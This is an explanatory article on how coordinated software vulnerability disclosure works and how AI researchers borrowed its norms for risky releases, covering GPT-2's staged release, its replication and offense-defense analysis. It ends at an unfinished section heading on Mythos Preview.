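# Software vulnerability disclosure as a model for publishing risky AI research

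## How software vulnerability disclosure works

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about a software flaw that an attacker could use. Whoever finds such a flaw has to decide whom to tell, how much to reveal and when. People in computer security have argued over that decision since the late 1980s and have developed working rules, most of them based on a deadline counted in days. From 2018 on, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers borrowed these rules, along with the name "responsible disclosure", to decide whether to publish work that others could misuse. AI companies also use them to handle reports of flaws in their own systems. How well the rules fit AI depends on what they do for ordinary software, where they are changing quickly because AI models now find flaws in large numbers.

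### From discovery to installed patch

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something it should not. For example, a program might set aside memory for a 32-character name but fail to check the name's length. A longer name then overwrites neighbouring memory, and a skilled attacker can write one that makes the computer run the attacker's own instructions. Code or instructions that use a vulnerability are called an *exploit*.

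The missing check poses little danger while nobody knows about it. A researcher who finds it could sell the details, and malicious buyers will almost always pay more than the *vendor*, the company or project that maintains the software, as Herr, Schneier and Morris note in *Taking Stock* (2017). The researcher could instead choose *full disclosure*, which means publishing the details of a vulnerability to everyone as early as possible, for example by posting them on a public mailing list the same afternoon. A third option is *coordinated disclosure* (formerly called "responsible disclosure"), in which the researcher tells the vendor privately first and the public later.

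A vendor that takes the report seriously reproduces the fault and writes a *patch*, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Here the patch might be a single line that checks the length. Once the vendor releases it, users have to install it, which can take hours for a browser that updates itself and years for equipment in a power station. If the vendor never answers, the researcher can turn to a coordinator, an outside body that helps researchers and vendors contact each other.

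Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the vulnerability, write an exploit and use it against computers that have not been updated. The patch still fixes the problem wherever it is installed, which is the main reason disclosure tends to favor defenders in software, but much depends on the order in which the steps happen.

In *Full Disclosure*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2001) described a graph of how dangerous a vulnerability is over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the vulnerability and jumps when somebody writes an exploit that unskilled people can run. It drops when the vendor issues a patch, but never to zero, because many computers remain unpatched. Schneier called the area under the line the "Window of Exposure". Everyone in the dispute wanted to shrink this area, but they disagreed about whether to do so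 by limiting who knows about the vulnerability or by publishing it to make the vendor release a patch sooner.

### The dispute over full disclosure

The first approach was to limit who knew about a vulnerability. CERT, a computer emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University now called the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), began work in 1988 and became a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. People who found vulnerabilities reported them to CERT, which verified the reports, alerted the vendors and published the details once a fix was available.

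When researchers waited for a fix before publishing, a vendor could avoid publication by never producing one. According to Schneier, many vulnerabilities went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public. The Bugtraq mailing list started in 1993 in response. People posted vulnerabilities there publicly, sometimes with a working exploit, and vendors rushed to fix them once the press was covering them.

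In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, argued against publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting vulnerabilities. *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) pointed to five worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer, which had done billions of dollars of damage in the past year. Each worm exploited a vulnerability for which somebody had published such instructions, and used the published techniques, in some cases with the same file names and identical exploit code. Culp wanted researchers to tell the vendor, wait for the patch, and then publish which products had the flaw, how much damage it could do and how to guard against it, but not how to exploit it.

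Schneier replied in November, and the two agreed on more than their essays' titles suggest. Schneier also wanted vendors to get a few weeks' advance notice, and he thought that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal. He opposed publishing vulnerabilities in critical systems that nobody could easily fix, such as air traffic control. But he refused to leave the timing of disclosure to the vendor.

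Later data support him on that point. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT and SecurityFocus to measure how disclosure changes the time vendors take to release a patch. It found that disclosure makes a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment, if it hasn't already done so. For example, if a vendor had a 2% chance each day of patching any unpatched vulnerability, half of its vulnerabilities would have a patch after about 34 days. With a 5% chance, half would have one after about 14 days. Vendors also patched more severe vulnerabilities faster, and open-source projects moved faster than closed-source companies.

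All of this concerns the release of patches, but Culp's complaint was largely about what happens afterwards. Vendors had patched the vulnerabilities long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year earlier, but few users had installed the patches. Culp took this to refute the idea that publicity frightens users into protecting themselves, and it does count against that idea. But his own remedy, secrecy until the patch was ready, would not have stopped worms that arrived months after the patch. If anything would have helped, it was holding back the exploit code for longer, until more users had installed the patches.

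Culp argued that people who run computers don't need the details of a vulnerability, just as nobody has to know how to cause a headache in order to take an aspirin. That seems right for an administrator whose only job is to install a patch. Schneier's case for publishing details was partly about other audiences. A vendor can dismiss a vague report as theoretical, as he accused Microsoft of doing, and outsiders cannot check that a patch works without demonstration code. Researchers also learn from each other's published mistakes. A rule that releases a warning first and the technical details later can serve both administrators and these other readers.

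The remaining argument for publishing a vulnerability is that attackers may already know about it. Culp had compared publication to shouting "fire" in a crowded movie house, and Schneier answered that there was a fire. Vulnerabilities do sometimes circulate among attackers for months before the vendor hears of them. But neither man could say how often this happens, and that frequency determines how long a vulnerability is worth keeping secret.

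### How the compromise became a set of deadlines

By the time of this exchange, others had already begun to write the compromise down. In June 2000, a researcher known as rain forest puppy announced a personal disclosure policy on Bugtraq. Rain forest puppy explained in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000) that vendors kept complaining that "we were never given a chance" or appealing to an unwritten standard of notice, so the policy put a standard in writing. The first version gave a vendor two days to make contact, followed by a five-day wait before publication.

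The revision that October followed more than 400 suggestions from readers. *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000) gave vendors five working days to send a first reply and then required a status update at least every five working days. A vendor that stopped responding could expect publication, but one that stayed in touch would get whatever time it needed, "within fair reason". The policy therefore set deadlines for communication but none for the patch. It also strongly discouraged payment, which might look like extortion. Vendors now routinely pay outsiders who report flaws, through standing offers called bug bounties.

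CERT/CC had once waited indefinitely for vendors, but it then set a true *disclosure deadline*, a date a certain number of days after the private report when the details are published, usually whether or not a patch exists. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000), posted on Bugtraq, announced that from 9 October CERT/CC would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, even if there was no patch. CERT/CC could still publish sooner if attackers were already using the vulnerability, or later if the repair meant changing an established standard.

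Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, chose a 90-day deadline, and from 2021 followed a rule it called "90 + 30". A vendor had up to 90 days to produce a fix. If it met that deadline, Project Zero withheld the details for another 30 days so that users could install the fix. The deadline addresses Schneier's worry about idle vendors, and the extra 30 days address Culp's worry about unpatched computers.

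The study by Arora and colleagues measured the effect of disclosure, which is slightly different from the effect of threatening to disclose on a known date. Cavusoglu and colleagues modeled the problem mathematically and concluded that a deadline is not always what produces the patch. Some vendors would patch without one to protect their customers. Others may find the patch so expensive that they would rather take the bad publicity, which leaves users with a public vulnerability and no patch. A deadline affects only the vendors in between, and their number will vary with the kind of software.

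### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

Keeping a vulnerability secret for any period carries the risk that someone hostile will find it before the period ends. When a second party independently finds the same vulnerability, this is called *rediscovery*, and early measurements suggested that it was rare. A 2017 RAND Corporation study, as reported by Herr and colleagues, found that other people rediscovered and made public only 5.76% of vulnerabilities within a year, and less than 1% within 90 days.

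Herr, Schneier and colleagues found higher rates. They examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. At least two different parties had reported 12.7% of these vulnerabilities before they became public. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. The Heartbleed vulnerability had been in OpenSSL for more than two years when a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm both found it within a few days of each other.

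These rates need some care. They come from people who filed reports, and an attacker who finds a vulnerability does not file one. The RAND researchers worked from a small private set of vulnerabilities that vendors did not yet know about, so the two studies did not sample the same thing. Timing matters as well. For Chrome and Android more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, which works out at something like 6% of serious Chrome vulnerabilities and 13% of Android ones. Even a 30-day secret would have been too long for those. (Part of the falling-off after the first month is an artifact, since nobody has much reason to report a vulnerability once the patch is out.)

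In November 2026 two of the most active finders announced shorter disclosure deadlines. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, wrote on 13 November that Project Zero now publishes 90 days after the report, and that this period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, and to 45 for all others. The change applies to vulnerabilities that Anthropic reports on or after 1 January 2027.

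Both organizations give rediscovery by AI as a reason. If one model can find a vulnerability, someone using another model is increasingly likely to find it too, and Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve. Neither organization gives a figure, so nobody can yet compare the new rate with the 12.7% rate from 2017. It is hard to doubt that the rate is rising, given that Silvanovich's team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it once found a few a year.

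Silvanovich's second reason is that language models have made it very quick to work backward from a patch to an exploit. Project Zero therefore treats the time needed as roughly zero, which she calls a reasonable though imperfect model of what attackers do. If so, the "+ 30" protects nobody and may mislead users into thinking that the details are still secret. Project Zero has dropped it and now counts the time to publication from the report alone. Before publishing, the team will no longer negotiate over whether a vulnerability counts as fixed.

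Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic shares details at the deadline or after a patch is released, whichever comes first, but it still generally withholds the full technical details until 30 days after the patch (45 days under the old rule). This wait is hard to reconcile with the claim that an attacker with a good model can rebuild the exploit from the patch in an afternoon. If that claim is right, the wait only slows down attackers who lack such a model or the skill to use it. That may still help, since the worms of 2001 came from people who copied others' work, but it will help less as capable models become cheaper.

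They also differ over severity. Anthropic gives less serious vulnerabilities an extra fifteen days. Silvanovich sees no reason to, because severity affects how much harm an attacker can do with a vulnerability, not how likely the attacker is to find it.

Project Zero asked the vendors to which it reports most about moving to a 30-day deadline at once. Their main objection was that attackers would get unfixed vulnerabilities while vendors were still rebuilding their repair processes. They also worried that a harsh deadline could push engineers to fix Project Zero's reports ahead of worse vulnerabilities reported by others, and that a vendor might stop trying if it knew it could not meet the date. This last worry is close to a theoretical result from Cavusoglu and colleagues, and it is why Project Zero is taking more than a year to make the change.

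### The same report under different rules

If the missing length check in the earlier example is a serious flaw, and the vendor receives the report on Monday, 1 March 2027, the publication date depends on who sent the report. The deadline is 31 March if Anthropic sent it, 15 April if it went through CERT/CC, and 30 April if Project Zero found the flaw.

If the vendor releases a patch on 20 March, Anthropic can announce the vulnerability then, and would normally withhold the full technical details until 19 April. Project Zero would still publish on 30 April, leaving users 41 days to install the patch. If the vendor took until 29 April, users would have only one day. The fixed date gives vendors a reason to patch early without anyone having to agree on a grace period.

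If the vendor doesn't respond, the finder can act sooner. Under RFPolicy, the finder could publish after 8 March. Anthropic would aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days, on 16 March, and keep the original deadline. A vendor that is making progress can ask Anthropic for 14 more days, which would move the deadline to 14 April. If attackers are already using the vulnerability, Anthropic's target is seven days, with seven more if the vendor is working on a fix and asks for them.

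Some fixes cannot meet any of these deadlines. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws in internet protocol specifications, which require many vendors to change their products together. Project Zero has made rare exceptions for hardware flaws, including the processor design flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Anthropic's new deadlines also do not cover vulnerabilities that a model found and no human has reviewed, and the company has not said which deadline applies to them, as Zorz points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

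In the questions and answers attached to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC calls 45 days a tough deadline for a large vendor and doubts that a shorter one would realistically help. This answer predates AI-written patches, but recent evidence supports it. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Many of the reports were recent, so the share will rise. However, 3,225 of them had gone to maintainers without the outside check that the rest received, which leaves the maintainers to weed out the false alarms. A deadline gives vendors a motive to fix vulnerabilities, which they mostly lacked in the 1990s, but it does not give open-source projects more engineers, and many have very few.

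Anthropic has itself had trouble keeping to the longer deadline. For each finding, it posts a hash, a fingerprint computed from the details, on a public ledger so that readers can later check the published report against it. Less than three weeks after the ledger opened, VulnCheck, a security company, counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit and were still secret. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it was holding overdue reports of serious vulnerabilities and gave the maintainers another 30 days. Zorz observes that those flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long. To avoid overloading maintainers, Anthropic includes a patch or a workaround with its reports where it can, and says it will agree on a pace with a project's maintainers before sending them a large batch.

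## Staged release and review before publication in AI

AI researchers have long published their work freely, often with the code and sometimes with the trained model. In the report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) made an early proposal to publish more selectively. They argued that AI is a *dual-use* technology, one that can serve harmful purposes as well as good ones, and that publishing every new capability also equips criminals and propagandists. One of their four main recommendations was to import practices from fields with more experience of this problem, such as computer security.

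### What the 2018 report proposed to borrow

Several of these practices would protect AI systems themselves. In *red teaming*, an organization has experts attack its systems so it can fix the weaknesses they find. A confidential reporting procedure would let outsiders tell an AI developer about a flaw, as they already can with ordinary software. Formal verification would prove mathematically that a system has some important property.

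Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings, as people in computer security do with exploits. A risk assessment before publication would determine how openly to share a particular result. Under selective sharing, only organizations with good security and ethical standards would receive it. Under "central access", a provider would run a model on its own computers and let customers use it without seeing the technical details, which is how most people now use AI. Brundage and colleagues offered these as questions for further research and acknowledged that risk assessments might be premature.

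The phrase "responsible disclosure" came to cover both kinds of proposal, which caused trouble later. Someone who finds a flaw in an AI system can report it to the vendor and wait for a patch. This doesn't work for a research result that makes it easier to write convincing lies, because no vendor can fix the problem.

Brundage and colleagues thought that restricting access to code would mainly hold back less capable attackers, since well-funded ones could steal it from the laboratory. They also warned that a company might cite the risk of misuse when its real motive was to stay ahead of competitors, and they wanted anyone who withheld research to explain why publicly.

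### GPT-2

A year later OpenAI, which Brundage had since joined, tried the idea on one of its own models. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a *language model*, or program trained to predict the next word in a text. GPT-2 had learned from 8 million web pages and could continue a prompt for a page or more in fairly coherent prose, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. Parameters, also called *model weights*, are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

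OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed fake news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts and spam as possible misuses, and described the release policy as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text, and the smallest of four versions of the model, GPT-2. It withheld the weights of the three larger versions, the training data and the training code.

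In February 2019, OpenAI gave no release date and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. The term *staged release*, which means releasing a model in steps and studying its effects between them, appeared in an update in May. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) called this a revision of OpenAI's stance. The company's later account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), presents staged release as the choice OpenAI made in February. OpenAI may well have intended a staged release from the start, but in February the company had not committed to releasing anything more.

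The releases then went as follows (OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million):

| 2019 | Version released | Published with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | First version of the *Release Strategies* report, a template agreement for sharing models |
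| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a model for detecting GPT-2's text |

Between releases, four academic partners studied the versions that were not yet public. Cornell University looked at whether people believe the model's text, the Middlebury Institute at how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon at its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin at whether software can detect its output. Their agreement required them to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission, but only on safety grounds. This gave the model's owner control over when outsiders could publish their findings, whereas someone who finds a software vulnerability can publish at the deadline even if the vendor objects.

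### What the partners found

The numbers OpenAI relied on most came from the Cornell study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain. For each of the three larger versions, OpenAI generated 300 news stories, all from the first sentence of one *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other stray text. About 200 people per version each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined these ratings into a credibility score out of 10, which averaged 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI said that the small size of the last increase made it more inclined to release the full model.

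That inference is reasonable but narrow. The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it to become significant with more respondents. They also noticed that the largest version's best stories did better, with 19 readers giving it perfect marks against 14 for the second-largest version. That is a difference of only five readers, but a propagandist can throw away the bad stories and use the good ones. Every story also started from the same sentence about a ship, so the scores are weak evidence about phishing emails or fake product reviews.

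Judging each version against the one before can also hide a large increase in risk, because a developer can divide the increase into steps small enough that each seems acceptable. The bigger jump in credibility came between the 355-million and 774-million versions, and OpenAI had released the latter in August, two months before Kreps and McCain reported these scores. By November, the only question was whether the full model was much more dangerous than one that was already public.

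The Middlebury researchers, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, tested whether GPT-2 could be used to produce extremist propaganda. They collected white-supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writings and *fine-tuned* GPT-2 on each collection, meaning they trained it further on those texts. They then had each model complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is", fed the last sentence of its answer back to it three times, and joined the pieces. Across about 50 such passages per model, the vocabulary and topics differed clearly by ideology. Some passages strayed, including a white-supremacist one that attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to Islam. The experiment showed that someone with a manifesto and moderate technical skill could produce propaganda that mostly kept to its message. The researchers had not yet tested whether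 readers would think it was genuine.

OpenAI monitored public forums where people organize disinformation and harassment. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no sign of anyone writing code to do it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early interest to press coverage and judged that the people involved knew little about machine learning. They acknowledged that such monitoring would miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with language models, including GPT-2.

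These findings don't establish whether the delay prevented misuse. The full model stayed private for the whole nine months of monitoring, so an absence of misuse could mean that the delay stopped people from misusing it or that hardly anyone wanted to. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, because interest faded even though a weaker version was available throughout. The delay did produce evidence that OpenAI lacked in February, and that evidence could have counted against releasing the full model. OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version it had just released, might change its plan.

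### The objections

Many machine-learning researchers thought the policy was for show. François Chollet, the creator of the Keras programming library, called it an irresponsible and fear-mongering publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society* (2019). Zachary Lipton, another researcher, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype, as Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) report in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*. OpenAI had made this suspicion more plausible by letting a few journalists try the full model before other researchers could.

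The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, raised the objection that bears most directly on the software model. It called the comparison with responsible disclosure a "misplaced analogy" for two reasons. Coordinated disclosure always ends in publication within a reasonable time, but OpenAI had set no date. There is also no vendor to approach about fake news, since society as a whole has to learn to cope with it. EFF added that no finite period of secrecy would reduce the risk, which would only grow as powerful institutions built their own versions.

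The first complaint was fair in February, and OpenAI partly met it in May, though it still named no date for the full model. The second is harder to answer, because the nearest thing to a patch may be software that detects generated text, or readers who are slower to believe what they read, and nobody could say when either would be ready. But the claim that waiting could never help seems too strong. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued for some delay in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He compared a sudden release to a *zero-day*, an attack through a vulnerability that defenders have had no chance to prepare for. He argued that people had ignored earlier warnings about language models, and that a couple of months would give them time to discuss the threat now that they could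 see what such a model did.

Howard also estimated the cost of training a copy instead of waiting those months. Training one in a month would take about 80 graphics processors, which Amazon rented out for roughly $50,000, and trial and error might double that. Buying eight processors and a machine to hold them would cost about $20,000, but training would take ten months. A foreign government that wanted to swing an election could easily pay either sum, while small organizations that might build defenses could not.

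Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, made a complaint similar to Howard's, telling an online panel that the policy would hurt students and researchers with the fewest resources and do little to stop malicious people from copying the work. OpenAI partly agreed, as Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release mainly affects attackers of low and middling skill. Such attackers can do a lot of damage, as the worms of 2001 showed, but in this case OpenAI had watched them lose interest.

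### The replications

OpenAI had announced GPT-2 and published a paper on how it was made, so replicating the model was not like independently rediscovering a vulnerability. Howard thought the hardest step in developing a technology is usually showing that it can be done, and OpenAI had already taken that step.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. None of them had released a full-sized copy to the public. Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released one, partly to show how feasible replication was. This gave the public a model similar to GPT-2 about six months after the announcement. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding such models slows research on countermeasures more than it slows replication, because the models are the best tools for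 recognizing their own text. OpenAI withheld its own model for more than two months after the Brown model came out, mostly to complete its test of staged release, as it said in November. By then others had released still larger models.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, made the opposite choice and withheld his model. He had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800 of his own money, far below Howard's estimate, because Google lent him the computing power for free. He announced that he would release it on 1 July and asked people to talk him out of it. An hour's conversation with three OpenAI staff members did not change his mind, but Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, eventually persuaded him. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), Leahy wrote that he still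 stood by most of his original arguments about GPT-2. He had changed his mind because he thought that somebody would one day build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then.

Leahy gave up less by withholding his model than it seemed at the time. On one standard test of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and Leahy's copy scored 43.79. In his *Addendum*, Leahy judged that his copy was probably less dangerous than the small version OpenAI had released in February, although someone could have used it as a shortcut to a better model. His case is good evidence that a norm can persuade a conscientious student, but much weaker evidence that it would persuade a company with a product to sell.

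OpenAI had tried to find out who else was building such models, but mostly failed. Laboratories keep unpublished work to themselves, and there was no equivalent of CERT/CC to ask. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that laboratories set up ways to tell each other about such work because, they argued, the effect of one laboratory's decision to publish often depends on what the others do.

### How people judged the experiment afterwards

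OpenAI acknowledged in February that some researchers could copy GPT-2, but said its policy would initially limit how many could and allow time for discussion. Jack Clark, its policy director, later defended the approach as practice. He argued that researchers would need past examples of how to handle risky work if they ever built an AI as capable as a person, and that OpenAI had to create its own because there were hardly any.

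People who work on policy mostly accepted this. According to a retrospective from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, they welcomed the effort to develop norms even though GPT-2 was not especially risky. Peter Eckersley, then research director of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, called the staged release a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. To some extent it did. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington staged the release of a similar model called Grover, and the company Hugging Face kept some of its own models private.

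The argument resumed in 2025, when OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the company's handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and attributed it to a belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. The company now preferred "iterative deployment", in which it releases systems and learns from how people use them. Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, replied that GPT-2's release had been iterative deployment and that nobody had based it on expecting a leap. He feared a new burden of proof, under which a company keeps releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. The documents from 2019 support Brundage on the motive, since OpenAI wrote that February about spam, impersonation and fake news and did not mention a leap.

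### Content, timing and distribution

Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone, who studied publication practices in biology and computer security, divided release into three choices, whereas much of the quarrel over GPT-2 treated it as a yes-or-no question. *Content* is what the researchers release, such as a program that anyone can run, the weights, the code, the training data, or only a paper describing the idea. *Timing* is when they release it. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, a longer paper from July 2019, lists options including a fixed date, a review every few months, a staged release, and waiting for an event such as another group publishing the same thing. *Distribution* is who receives it, from the general public down to people who have asked for access and passed a check.

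OpenAI's February release was open to anyone but left out the full model, and OpenAI had not decided when to release the rest. The partnerships instead gave the full model to very few people. Software disclosure has fairly settled rules for who receives information, what they receive and when, with a deadline governing the timing.

Whittlestone and Ovadya also point out that most AI research was never fully open. Few researchers publish a complete working system, and many leave out data or code needed to repeat the work, usually for practical or commercial reasons. This weakens the charge that OpenAI had broken with a tradition of total openness, though Whittlestone and Ovadya acknowledge that it doesn't show these omissions are harmless.

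They trace the disagreement to three kinds of belief. The first is about which risk is worse, misuse by outsiders or the concentration of AI in a few rich companies and countries. The second is about whether restricting a release achieves anything if someone else will soon build the same system. The third is about how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive, which determines whether it is worth practicing restricted release now. These beliefs explain much of what happened with GPT-2. Anandkumar doubted that restriction would work. Leahy shared some of those doubts but changed course because of what he came to believe about future systems. Evidence about GPT-2 alone would not have resolved their disagreement.

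### Review without a deadline

OpenAI and the Partnership on AI began working on publication norms in 2019, and in May 2021 the Partnership published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which made six recommendations. It recommended that researchers disclose more in their papers about the possible consequences of their work, and make discussing those consequences a normal part of research. Research leaders should review the consequences earlier in a project, and commend researchers who identify harmful ones. Conferences and journals should make a paper's treatment of consequences one of their peer review criteria, and set up a separate process for judging papers that carry particular risks.

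All six concern reporting and review. None sets a disclosure deadline or determines how long a laboratory may withhold something it considers dangerous. In software, a deadline lets the finder of a vulnerability pressure the vendor. But a laboratory that withholds its own model is both finder and vendor, and no outsider has the details to publish if the laboratory takes too long.

Some machine-learning conferences have started asking authors about the consequences of their research. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, then replaced the statement with a checklist the next year. By 2025 authors had to state on the checklist whether their paper discussed possible harms to society and, if they were releasing data or a model with a high risk of misuse, what safeguards they had put in place. They could answer "no" if they gave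 a reason. ICML, a conference of similar standing, began requiring an impact statement in 2024, but offered a stock sentence for authors who saw nothing they needed to highlight.

These rules make authors think, or at least write, about misuse, and a worried reviewer can refer the paper for an ethics review. But many authors post a paper online before or soon after they submit it, so by the time a reviewer objects, anyone who wanted the method may already have it. The Partnership's advice to review consequences earlier in a project would help, but it leaves the decision with the laboratory.

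## When publishing helps defenders more than attackers

A laboratory that reviews its own work for possible misuse has to judge whether publishing it would help attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, listed the factors this depends on. They took the term *offense-defense balance* from scholars of war, who use it for the relative ease of attacking and defending, and applied it to pieces of knowledge.

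Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after the dispute over GPT-2, in which both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, defended the immediate publication of his team's language model by arguing that researchers need access to dangerous tools to guard against them, as in information security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two students who had released a copy of GPT-2, objected to OpenAI's long delay because software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe accepted that such arguments often make sense for software, but thought AI researchers could not take them for granted.

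### What attackers gain

Publication does little for attackers who would have had the knowledge anyway, a possibility Shevlane and Dafoe call *counterfactual possession*. An attacker might make the discovery independently or get it from another attacker. A government running a disinformation campaign, for example, may well employ people who could have done the research. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, because publication can still help less capable ones.

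Attackers must also find the published knowledge, understand it and have whatever resources they need to apply it. A finished program can be enough to do harm, while a theoretical paper might take months of engineering and expensive hardware to use. Some defensive knowledge helps attackers too, since anyone who knows how a detector works can look for ways around it.

Publication most helps attackers who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and its width depends on what the researchers publish. If only a handful of scientists could have made the discovery, publication helps almost every capable attacker. If the disclosure includes a ready-made exploit, it also helps people with little skill. A single AI paper can have several of these zones. The main idea helps strong research groups that had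 not thought of it, the code helps people who could not have written it from the description, and the weights help people who cannot afford the training. When OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 but withheld the largest model, it mainly held back this last group.

### What defenders gain

How much publication helps defenders, like how much it helps attackers, depends on whether they would have gained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. A large company such as Facebook employs many AI researchers and may well discover a technique before the people who would misuse it on its platform. Publication can also alert defenders to a danger, but this helps much more when there are many hidden weaknesses, as in software, than when there is one obvious way to misuse a technology.

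Publication then has to lead to a solution, which depends on how many people will work on one, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to deploy. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. For some knowledge, hardly any defense exists. The blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, for example, helps a country build a bomb but does not help its neighbors protect themselves from one.

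These factors favor publishing software vulnerabilities. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, and distributing it is usually easy. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a vulnerability on their own, because finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. AI misuse more often exploits how people interact, which is harder to change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities does.

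### Three disclosures compared

The table applies these factors to three disclosures. The second is a voice-cloning method, which criminals had already used by 2019 to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The third is a hypothetical unrestricted release, in April 2026, of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at hacking. Anthropic restricted the actual release to organizations that would use the model to secure software.

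| Factor | Software vulnerability | Voice-cloning method | Claude Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, through rediscovery | Some governments would, most fraudsters would not | Probably, once rival models catch up |
| Can attackers use it? | Easily if an exploit comes with it | Easily once somebody turns it into a tool | Easily, since the model does most of the work |
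| Would defenders get it anyway? | Often not, if the flaw is well hidden | They can foresee the threat without the method | Large companies might, small projects would not |
| Can defenders use it? | Yes, the vendor knows the code | Only to build detectors | Yes, to search their own code |
| Who works on a solution? | The vendor | Nobody in particular | Vendors and volunteers, many of them overloaded |
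| Does a solution exist? | Yes, a patch | Partly, such as calling back to check | A patch for each flaw, but none for the ability to find more |
| What does spreading it cost? | Little, if the software updates itself | A lot, because people must change their habits | Little per patch, but a lot in total |

Disclosing the software vulnerability helps defenders more than attackers, at least once the vendor has had time to write a patch, while disclosing the voice-cloning method helps attackers more. Mythos Preview is harder to judge because the harm occurs through software, so defenders can again write patches, but they need a very large number of them.

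### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

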